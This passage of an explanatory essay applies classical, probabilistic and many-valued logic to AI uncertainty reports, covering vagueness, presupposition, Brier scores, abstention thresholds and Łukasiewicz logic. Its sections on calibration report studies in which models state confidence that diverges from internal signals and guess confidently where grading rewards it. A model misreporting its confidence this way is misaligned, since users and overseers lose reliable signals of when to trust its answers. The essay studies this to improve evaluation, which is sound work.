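# Boolean-valued and many-valued logic as models of how an AI system reports its own uncertainty

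## What a report of uncertainty says, and where true or false is not enough

When an AI system answers a question, it often adds how sure it is, with "definitely", "probably", "70%" or "I don't know". Logicians and philosophers have built several kinds of mathematics that could describe what such a self-report of uncertainty means. These differ mainly in how they treat bivalence, the principle that every statement has exactly one of two truth values, true or false. Classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, rests on bivalence. Many-valued logics add further values. Boolean-valued semantics also adds values, but arranges them so that every law of classical logic still holds.

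A statement's truth value is its status with respect to the facts. For example, "Paris is in France" has the value true. Under bivalence, "The number of trees in Norway is even" is either true or false, although nobody has counted. A connective is a word or symbol, such as "and", "or" or "not", that builds longer statements out of shorter ones. It is truth-functional if the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. "And" is truth-functional because "A and B" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. "Because" is not truth-functional, since "The match ended early because it rained" can be false even if the match ended early and it rained.

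According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, George Boole and Gottlob Frege, who did much to create two-valued logic, both acknowledged exceptions to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Boole made an exception for statements about an undecided future, and Frege for sentences about fictional characters. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz began to question the principle around 1910, and in 1920 he published the first explicit many-valued system, which had three truth values.

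### Five claims for a model that may answer only "true" or "false"

A language model can be required to answer only "true" or "false". *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a paper on drawing factual evidence from language models, uses this format in a prompt that presents a statement and offers only the options "(A) True (B) False". Suppose a model must judge five claims this way.

1. A certain road bridge opened in 1932. (The model does not know the date.)
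2. A man who measures 1.75 m is tall.
3. Ana has stopped smoking. (She never smoked.)
4. The shop is 500 metres away. (The distance is 520 metres.)
5. The model's answer to this very question is wrong.

**The bridge.** Either the bridge opened in 1932 or it did not, and an archive somewhere may hold the answer. A model limited to "True" or "False" can only guess, and a reader cannot tell its guess from knowledge. The claim itself is fine, but the reporting format is inadequate, and allowing a percentage or an "I don't know" would fix it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes the correct answer in such cases as fixed and the model as uncertain which of a set of possible worlds it is in. Engineers can even extract a percentage from the two-way format by dividing the probability that the model will output "True" by the combined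 probability of "True" and "False". For example, probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18 give 0.7, or 70%. The same calculation produces a number for the other four claims, but it is much less clear what that number measures.

A model may have the exact heights of a man and everyone else, and still be unable to determine whether he is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* treats a man of 1.8 m as a borderline case that neither measurement nor analysis of the word "tall" can settle. It distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method of inquiry cannot settle (you cannot tell by looking, but you could by using a scale), from absolute ones, which no method can settle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise finds "no absolute answer" for a man of 180 cm.

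A clarifying question helps only a little. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has blurred boundaries. If the model asks "tall among whom?" and learns that the standard is eighteenth-century Frenchmen, some heights will still be borderline.

Not everyone agrees that the claim lacks a truth value. Suppose that one millimetre never makes the difference between a man who is tall and one who is not. Then if a man of 2 m is tall, so is a man of 1.4 m, since we can go from one height to the other a millimetre at a time. This is the sorites paradox. Classical logic can block the conclusion only by denying the supposition, which means accepting that tallness ends at some exact millimetre. Epistemicists, among them Timothy Williamson, accept this and hold that nobody can know where the threshold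 lies. On their view, the claim that the man is tall is like the claim about the bridge, except that nobody can look up the answer. Critics find it incredible that rough everyday usage could fix so exact a line. Epistemicists reply that speakers don't have to decide where every boundary lies, because much of meaning is settled by default.

If the model answers "true" to "Ana has stopped smoking", it implies that Ana once smoked. If it answers "false", a listener will conclude that she still smokes, which also implies that she smoked before. Both answers mislead because "stop" is a presupposition trigger, a word that makes a sentence take another claim for granted. Linguists test for this with negation. "Ana hasn't stopped smoking" still suggests that she used to smoke, and so does the question "Has Ana stopped smoking?" An ordinary consequence of the original sentence, such as that Ana does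 not smoke now, no longer follows when the sentence is negated.

In 1968, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this pattern to argue against bivalence. Let A be "Ana has stopped smoking" and B be "Ana used to smoke". Suppose that A and not-A both entail B. In classical logic, either A or not-A must be true, so B must be true whatever the facts are, which would make it a logical truth like "Ana smokes or she doesn't". But B is an ordinary claim about Ana's past, and in this case it is false. So we must reject either one of the two entailments or bivalence.

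Frege and later Peter Strawson gave up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) traces to them the definition that A presupposes B when B is true in every case in which A is either true or false. If B is not true, A has no truth value, so the model needs "neither" as a possible answer.

Defenders of bivalence give up the entailment from "Ana hasn't stopped smoking" to "Ana used to smoke." In 1905 Bertrand Russell analysed "The king of France is bald" as claiming, in part, that a king exists, which makes the sentence false. By the same treatment, "Ana has stopped smoking" means that she used to smoke and now does not. If she never smoked, that is false and its negation is true, so the negation doesn't entail that she once smoked. This fits some ordinary speech, such as "Ana hasn't stopped smoking,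 she never smoked." Defenders of Strawson's view can answer that "not" has two meanings, one that preserves the presupposition and one that cancels it, but their answer is weakened by the fact that linguists have yet to find a language with a separate word for each. Robert Stalnaker attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences. On his account, a speaker who says that Ana has stopped smoking normally expects the listener to take her past smoking for granted, and a failed presupposition need not leave the sentence without a truth value.

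Intuitions about particular sentences do not settle the dispute. If someone points at an empty chair and says that the king of France is sitting in it, most people will call the statement false, not truth-valueless. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* broadly accepts one explanation, that such sentences have a false presupposition and also contain a second falsehood that does not depend on it. Ana's case has no second falsehood of that kind, which makes "neither" more attractive there. Compound sentences add a difficulty for anyone who adopts a third value. "If Ana has stopped smoking, she can run the marathon" presupposes that she used to smoke, while "If Ana used to smoke, she has stopped" does not. If she never smoked, the rules for "if" therefore have to leave the first sentence without a truth value but give the second sentence a truth value.

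Whichever theory is right, a bare "false" leaves the listener with a false belief, and the useful reply is "She never smoked". Models often fail to give such replies. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested several widely used systems on questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, were 2–11% more accurate than the others but still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions. Some of these failures probably occurred because the model did not know the assumption was false, and others because it lacked a suitable reply.

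In the shop example, all the facts are known and no word is vague. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, holds that such loose statements are literally false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. In his model, "500 metres" means exactly that length, and the context surrounds it with a "halo" of other lengths that differ from it in ways nobody present cares about, perhaps 450 to 550 metres for someone out on a walk. The word "exactly" shrinks the halo. Part of his evidence is that "The shop is 500 metres away, and it is 520 metres away" sounds contradictory, but would not with "about 500 metres". *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* considers whether "800 miles" could have an extra meaning that covers 796 miles, and counts Lasersohn's evidence as strong reason to treat such statements as strictly false.

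Armstrong takes the opposite side in *Truth and imprecision*. He argues that one sentence can express several contents at once in a given context, and that someone speaking loosely can be literally truthful by way of one of them. He also warns against confusing imprecision with vagueness. If someone reports that 8,000 people attended a rally when 7,998 did, the report is imprecise even if every word in it has sharp boundaries.

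Both accounts keep truth and falsity as the only values, so the shop example challenges bivalence less than the tall man or Ana does. A third option is to call the claim "mostly true" and give it a number, but this requires a rule for converting the 20-metre error into a degree of truth. Lasersohn sees little hope for a general measure of closeness to the truth, and a surveyor would need a different rule from a walker. The rule would also depend on wording, since Krifka observes that round numbers in measurements suggest an approximate reading, so "500 metres" allows more error than "520 metres". The person who asked needs to know the distance more than whether the claim counts as true.

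**The question about itself.** If the model answers "true" to the claim that its answer is wrong, the answer is right exactly when it is wrong, which is a contradiction. If it answers "false", the answer is right exactly when it is not wrong. That is consistent, but nothing in the world determines whether the answer is right. With slightly different wording, neither answer works, as in the title question of Bentzen's *Is the Answer to this Question No?* (2007). "Yes" is mistaken because the reply was not "no", and "no" is mistaken because it denies what the reply itself has just made true. The article on self-reference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older example. A word is "heterological" if it does not describe itself, as "German" is not a German word. Answering either yes or no to whether "heterological" is heterological leads to a contradiction. These puzzles are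 related to the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false", and more research would not help the model with any of them.

### "Neither" and "unknown"

An obvious repair is to add a third button, but its label can mean two different things. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" means that the model's knowledge supports both the statement and its negation too weakly. Formally, both probabilities fall below set thresholds. The bridge statement would fall into this class. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, use the same word for the opposite situation, where the facts are complete and only the truth value is missing, so they deliberately avoided the label "unknown". If five patients take a drug and only three improve, "The patients improved" does not seem true, and neither does "The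 patients didn't improve".

Seven open-weight models answered "True", "False" or "Neither" on 1,000 items built from 100 such scenarios. They handled "All the patients improved" and "Not all the patients improved" almost perfectly, but rarely used "Neither" consistently on the plain pair. With a simple prompt, no model answered "Neither" to both sentences in more than 15% of scenarios. The positive sentence drew "Neither" in 40% of cases, while the negated one drew "Neither" in only 8% and "False" in 84%.

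These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far from the strongest of 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to the strongest ones. Whether "False" is a mistake depends on the theory. Adults often judge both sentences neither completely true nor completely false, but Lasersohn gives "The townspeople are asleep" the same truth conditions as "All the townspeople are asleep", and by that standard "The patients improved" is false. The experiment still shows that a model with a third option available may hardly use it.

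### Content, credence and report

When a model says "I am fairly sure the bridge opened in 1932", someone could grade three things. The content is the claim about the bridge. The credence is the model's degree of belief in that claim, usually a probability. With a credence of 0.8, risking four dollars to win one on the claim is a fair bet. The report is what the model says about that belief.

| | Yes | In between | No |
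|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the bridge opened in 1932 | It opened in May 1932 | The footpath opened in December 1932, the roadway in March 1933 | It opened in 1935 |
| Credence: how strongly the model believes it | Close to 1 | 0.8 | Close to 0 |
| Report: "I am fairly sure" | The credence is 0.8 | The credence is 0.65, at the blurred edge of "fairly sure" | The credence is 0.2 |

The content of a report can have any degree of truth, whatever the model believes. If a bridge dates from 1932, a model with credence 0.8 in 1935 makes an honest mistake when it reports being "fairly sure" of that year. A model with credence 0.2 in 1932 that reports being "fairly sure" of it misreports its belief but gives its user the right year. The report's accuracy depends more closely on the credence, because the report is about the credence, but the credence doesn't always settle whether the wording is accurate.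 At a credence of 0.8, "fairly sure" is accurate, "certain" is false, and "very sure" is debatable.

Moore's paradox shows that the content of a sentence can be true even when nobody can sensibly assert it. An example is "The shop has closed, but I don't think it has". This can easily be true, because a shop can close without the speaker's knowledge. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 such sentences. The models generally rated them between coherent sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without it. The models therefore respond to the difference between asserting words and merely uttering them, but they do not seem to do so by working out what a speaker believes. Their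 judgements about who could say such a sentence did not match their own choices when they played the speaker, and their written reasoning tended to recall the paradox as a known rule.

A language model may not have credences at all. Matta and colleagues use credence as a standard of comparison without assuming that any model meets it. They also distinguish it from the variation in a model's answers when someone asks the same question many times, which comes from random sampling and need not reflect doubt about the world. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, so a single verbal statement is not enough. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak agreement between reports and internal signals across 30 models. Kumaran's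 *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence better predicts whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is correct.

A degree of truth is a property of the statement, whereas a credence depends on what someone knows. If a cup in plain view is half full, a person who accepts degrees of truth might give "The cup is full" the value 0.5, even with nothing left to find out. If the cup is instead behind a screen and equally likely to be brimming or empty, "The cup is full" has a credence of 0.5, which will change to 1 or 0 once someone looks. People easily confuse the two in conversation, partly because learning that a case is borderline also makes them less willing to assert either side. For example, someone who learns that a ferry is only borderline seaworthy stops claiming to know that it is seaworthy.

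The confusion matters for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and success rate. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of a hundred claims and about seventy are true, it is well calibrated at that level. Matta and colleagues point out that a model with 60% accuracy could assign 60% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, although its confidence would never distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Measuring calibration also requires known correct answers, which exist in the bridge example but not in the tall man example. A tester who labels the claim about the tall man "true" or "false" has taken a side on vagueness before the test begins.

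There are four main ways to model an intermediate report such as "probably" or "0.7":

- Probability over two truth values: the content is simply true or false, and the number measures credence in it.
- Degrees of truth: the content itself has a value between 0 and 1, as in Łukasiewicz logic, where "not" takes x to 1 − x.
- Boolean-valued semantics: the content has a value in a Boolean algebra, a set of values that obeys all the classical laws for "and", "or" and "not", such as all the subsets of a collection of possible situations.
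- Separate extra values: the content may be neither true nor false (a gap) or both true and false (a glut).

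## Two truth values and a probability

Standard probability theory keeps bivalence, so every proposition is either true or false and only credence comes in degrees. This approach needs no new logic, and it has well-developed methods for scoring stated confidence and for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

### The axioms and the Brier score

Let P(A) be the credence in a claim A. Credences are probabilities if they obey three axioms:

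- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, such as "The bridge opened in 1932 or it didn't".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

It follows that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), so a model with credence 0.7 that the bridge opened in 1932 must have credence 0.3 that it did not.

Suppose a model breaks this rule and has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. If it treats credences as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if A is true, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if A is false. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. This is a simple case of the Dutch book argument for the axioms. The argument relies on bivalence, because A must be either true or false for exactly one ticket to pay out.

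Scoring a report also requires an outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that researchers now use widely for language models. If a model reports confidence r, its penalty is (1 − r)² when the claim is true and r² when it is false. A model with credence 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero at r = 0.7, so 0.7 is the best report. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that the expected score is best only when the report equals the credence. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the same model would do best by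 claiming certainty.

The Brier score gives a second argument for the probability axioms. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A receive a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, while credences of 0.5 in each receive 0.50, so the first pair is worse in every case. However, a proper score can't make a model well informed. A model with credence 0.7 in the wrong year minimizes its expected penalty, calculated from that credence, by reporting 0.7, and its actual penalty is 0.49.

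### Forced answers and guessing

If a model may answer only "true" or "false", credences of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce the answer "true". Suppose the model is well calibrated and has a hundred claims at each credence. It will answer "true" 200 times and be right about 150 times. A user who checks its record will have 75% confidence in every answer, which is too much for half of them and too little for the rest. Someone who needs 90% reliability could use the hundred answers with credence 0.99, but can't tell which ones they are.

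Allowing "I don't know" would recover some of this information, but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has credence q in its best answer, its expected score is q for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining, so always guessing maximizes its expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

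Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models still produce confident falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a calibrated model will make some errors after this stage even if its training text contains none. To do so, they turn any model that writes answers into a classifier that judges whether an answer is valid, and show that the rate of errors in writing is at least roughly twice the rate of errors in judging. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so judgements about them are often wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model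 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors are not inevitable for every system, since one that always says "I don't know" makes none.

The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to abstain. But developers judge their models by benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

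As a remedy, they propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. For a model with credence q in its answer, the expected score from answering is q − λ(1 − q), which is positive exactly when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The grader sets λ = t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only when q is above a chosen threshold t. The expected score is then (q − t)/(1 − t).

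| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering with credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 paper uses 3.

Threshold grading and the Brier score are closely related. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that states a confidence r and a user who accepts the answer only if r is at least t. They rescale the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which leaves the threshold at t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2r − r² if the answer is right and −r² if it is wrong. This equals one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A single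 honest percentage therefore settles whether to answer or abstain at every level of caution a user might have, whereas "I don't know" conveys only that the credence fell below some threshold, which the user may not know.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The remedy works only if models change their behaviour when the stated penalty changes, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would lose points for an error, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even those from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test on which they were mostly wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when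 deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hard test, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not used. But every model still scored below zero, so each would have done better by always abstaining. This was partly because the models were overconfident, which a decision rule cannot correct if it uses their stated confidence without adjusting it.

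Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their 2026 paper. They stated the rule as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining scores 0.75 points and a right answer scores 1, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

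The same paper tested whether stated rules give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because some of the discarded answers were right. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. This supports the claim about incentives, even though the models followed the thresholds imperfectly.

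Models may use their confidence but apply a threshold of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies this possibility in an older model, GPT-4o. A confidence measure computed from the model's output probabilities predicted its abstentions better than the other measures tried. When the instructions gave no threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

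Training a model to follow stated thresholds proved difficult, even though the formula is simple. Wu and colleagues stated a random threshold in each training question and rewarded a small model by the rule above. The model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once, and trained the model to state its confidence instead.

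*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The division therefore cancels out the size of the penalty, which was the main difference between thresholds. The penalty's size still has some effect in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare.

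They dropped the division and shrank all the rewards at high thresholds, by an amount that grew during training, so that huge penalties would not outweigh everything else. Shrinking the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one by the same factor leaves the best decision unchanged. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it had clearly learned to respond to the target, but it still fell short of 90%.

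A high abstention rate can also mislead. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold also had little effect on some other models that still answered a third or more of the questions in this format, so a lack of room for abstention to rise doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

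Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they didn't need self-knowledge. A model told 70% should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it if the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly depended on the threshold. Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the threshold, so differences between studies may partly reflect how they phrased the rule.

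These failures do not count against using two truth values and a probability as a standard. The researchers found them by comparing what the models did with what a model with a given credence should do under the theory. But all of these tests used questions with a known right answer.

### Whether a man of 1.75 m is tall

"Tall" causes trouble because its answer key is in dispute. Kalai and colleagues mention a related gap in their theory. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones is an error, but the question doesn't show that. They suggest extending the theory to include such hidden context. Some Bayesians, who model reasoning as updating probabilities, treat vagueness in general this way. They treat a word's meaning as a hidden variable, which an agent cannot observe directly but can infer from evidence such as the rest of the conversation.

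For "tall", the hidden variable could be the minimum height that counts. Suppose that a model knows the man's height exactly and considers four possible minimums:

| Minimum height for "tall" | Model's probability | Is a man of 1.75 m tall? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 m | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1.74 m | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1.78 m | 0.3 | No |
| 1.82 m | 0.2 | No |

The first two rows add up to 0.5, which is the model's credence that the man is tall. For a man of 1.80 m, the credence is 0.8. Within each row the claim is either true or false, so classical logic still holds. "He is tall or he isn't" is true in every row, so it has probability 1. If the user turns out to be talking about jockeys, the model shifts probability towards lower minimum heights and becomes more confident that the man is tall.

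This treatment also explains why the sorites paradox is so persuasive. There are 600 one-millimetre steps between 2 m and 1.4 m. If a man of 2 m is definitely tall and a man of 1.4 m definitely isn't, the minimum height for being tall must fall within one of those steps. If each step is equally likely to contain it, each claim of the form "this millimetre makes no difference" has a probability of 599/600. It is therefore reasonable to be nearly certain of each claim on its own, even though they cannot all be true.

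Those who favour degrees of truth object that vagueness is not a kind of uncertainty. Suppose someone allows for the looseness of "sphere" by being 85% confident that the Earth is a sphere. Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so it seems they should be at least 85% confident that this is true of the Earth, which is absurd because the Earth has mountains. A defender of hidden meanings has a good answer. If "sphere" is strict, the Earth is not a sphere. If "sphere" is loose enough to include the Earth, the points on a sphere's surface are only approximately equally far from its centre. No single meaning makes both premises true, so the absurd conclusion does not follow.

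A more serious objection is that there may be no correct meaning to find. A friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a century may never have considered whether that includes the case where our descendants have altered their genes so much that they are a new species. The friend's answer might depend on how someone put the question. Bayesians reply that a hidden variable can stay uncertain even when the agent knows every physical fact, including the state of the friend's brain.

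Statistical physics offers a precedent. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. If the gas has 200 velocity components, an agent that knows all of them can still estimate the temperature only with an uncertainty of roughly 10%. If the particles are all that exists in the model's world, no further information could reduce that uncertainty.

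The precedent shows that such uncertainty is mathematically consistent, but not that the claim about the man is true or false. Once the model knows his height and everything about how people use "tall", no further discovery could reveal which row of the table is correct. If no row is correct, a bet on his being tall never pays out, and there is no outcome from which to calculate a Brier score. The two arguments for obeying the probability axioms then no longer apply, and neither does the argument for reporting 0.5 rather than 0.4.

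Williamson's account supplies the missing outcome. If one row is correct whether or not anyone can find out, the man is either tall or not, and a report of 0.5 has a definite Brier penalty of 0.25. Williamson also explains why nobody could know which row is correct. The way people use "tall" fixes its boundary, and slightly different usage would have moved it slightly. Suppose the boundary is 1.746 m, and someone correctly judges that a man of 1.75 m is tall. Had usage put the boundary at 1.754 m, that person would almost certainly have made the same judgement and been wrong. A true belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. Knowledge therefore requires a margin for error, and borderline cases lie within that margin.

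This is the most thorough defence of bivalence for the man of 1.75 m, but it has no practical use in testing a model, because graders can't apply a penalty that nobody can calculate, even if it exists.

In practice, a tester would ask people whether the man is tall. Suppose half of a large group of graders say he is. A model that reports 0.5 for him, and for other men who divide the graders equally, is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of what a randomly chosen grader will say. But this number depends on the grading procedure as well as on the man. Suppose 60% of graders call a slightly taller man tall. With his height and the meaning of "tall" unchanged, the calibrated report is 0.6 if one random grader decides, but about 0.98 if the majority of 101 random graders decides.

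In the bridge case, a prediction about graders is easy to distinguish from a credence in the claim. If the model has seen the archive and half the graders are misinformed, it should give 0.5 to "A random grader will say 1932" and nearly 1 to "The bridge opened in 1932". Williamson can draw the same distinction for the tall man, since the graders may be divided about something that has an answer. Without a hidden boundary, it is hard to say what a credence in the claim that the man is tall would measure. The 0.5 indirectly indicates that speakers disagree about whether a man of his height is tall, but it does not mean that he is half tall.

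A single 0.5 also doesn't show the user whether the uncertainty is about the man's height or about the meaning of "tall". One model may report 0.5 because it has no information about his height, and another because it has his height, 1.75 m, and people disagree about whether that is tall. Measuring him would help only the first model. Under a stated threshold of 0.75, both would output "I don't know", which would wrongly suggest that the second lacks a fact. A Bayesian model can represent the two cases differently, because it has separate probabilities for the man's height and for the meaning of "tall", but a single reported number combines them. The user would learn more from "He is 1.75 m, and people disagree about whether that is tall" than from any percentage.

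## Truth as a number between 0 and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic

Łukasiewicz logic gives statements degrees of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), so "He is tall" can be partly true of a man who is 1.75 m tall. Łukasiewicz at first added only one value to true and false, because he wanted to allow for statements about the future that are not yet either.

### The open future and the third value

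Łukasiewicz considered the statement "I shall be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of next year" and assumed that nothing had yet determined whether he would be there. He argued that his presence would be necessary if the statement were already true and impossible if it were already false. Both results contradict the assumption, so he concluded that the statement must have a third value, which he wrote as ½ and called "the possible". The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* traces the problem to Aristotle, who asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today.

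Łukasiewicz's motive for developing the new logic was partly moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014) quotes a 1918 lecture in which he declared "a spiritual war upon all coercion". He thought two-valued logic was a kind of coercion because it left no room for free action. He gave the lecture shortly before leaving his university for a government post, and first presented the new logic in detail in two talks in Lwów in June 1920.

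The argument's step from "true now" to "necessary" is weak. If Łukasiewicz turns up in Warsaw, anyone who predicted it a year earlier was right, but it doesn't follow that Łukasiewicz had no choice. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham had also considered a third value, and concluded that freedom gives no reason to reject bivalence.

The value of a compound statement mostly depends on how its undetermined parts could turn out. If A is undetermined and B is true, "A and B" could still turn out either way, so it has the value ½. If B is false, "A and B" is already false. Łukasiewicz made an exception for "If A then B" when both parts are undetermined. The same reasoning would give it ½, but he gave it 1 so that "If I am in Warsaw, I am in Warsaw" would be a logical truth. He did accept that "A or not-A" has the value ½ when A does.

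This is awkward for statements about the future. At noon on 21 December, Łukasiewicz will either be in Warsaw or not, so "I shall be there or I shall not" looks certain already. "I shall be there and I shall not" also has the value ½, although no future could make it true. These problems arise because the logic is truth-functional, so "A and B" must have the same value whenever both parts have the value ½, whether B is an unrelated prediction or the negation of A. The third value therefore works poorly as a model of what is still undecided. It is easier to defend for borderline cases, since people do say that a man of middling height is and isn't tall.

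### From three values to infinitely many

In 1922 Łukasiewicz extended his rules to all the numbers from 0 to 1. He wrote in 1930 that only systems with three or infinitely many values had philosophical significance, because possibility either has no degrees or has infinitely many. He preferred infinitely many, and hoped to connect them with probability. He had already used fractions as truth values in a 1913 book, where "x is a black ball in this urn" has the value ¾ if three of the four balls are black. According to *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility* (Simons, 2014), he knew by 1935 at the latest, from an article by Alfred Tarski, that simply equating probabilities with truth values would not work, because probabilities, unlike his truth values, are not truth-functional. Some forty years after he proposed them, such systems became known as "fuzzy logic", and logicians now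 apply them mainly to vagueness.

Suppose that A has the value x and B has the value y. The rules are:

| Statement | Value | Value when x = 0.7 and y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − x | 0.3 |
| If A then B | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.9 |
| A or B (weak) | max(x, y) | 0.7 |
| A and B (weak) | min(x, y) | 0.6 |
| A or B (strong) | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| A and B (strong) | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |

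A conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its truth value is 1 minus the difference between the two parts' values. For example, if the first part is 0.7 true and the second is 0.6 true, the conditional is 0.9 true.

Łukasiewicz logic has two versions of "or" because classical logic has several equivalent ways to define the word, and they stop being equivalent once there are values between 0 and 1. The strong "or" treats "A or B" as "If not A, then B". The rule for conditionals then gives 1 − (1 − x) + y, which is x + y, capped at 1. The weak "or" treats it as "If B follows from A, then B", which the same rule turns into the larger of x and y. When x and y are both 0 or 1, both versions agree with classical logic.

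For a man who is tall to degree 0.5, "He is tall or he is not tall" has these values:

- Weak: max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5
- Strong: min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1

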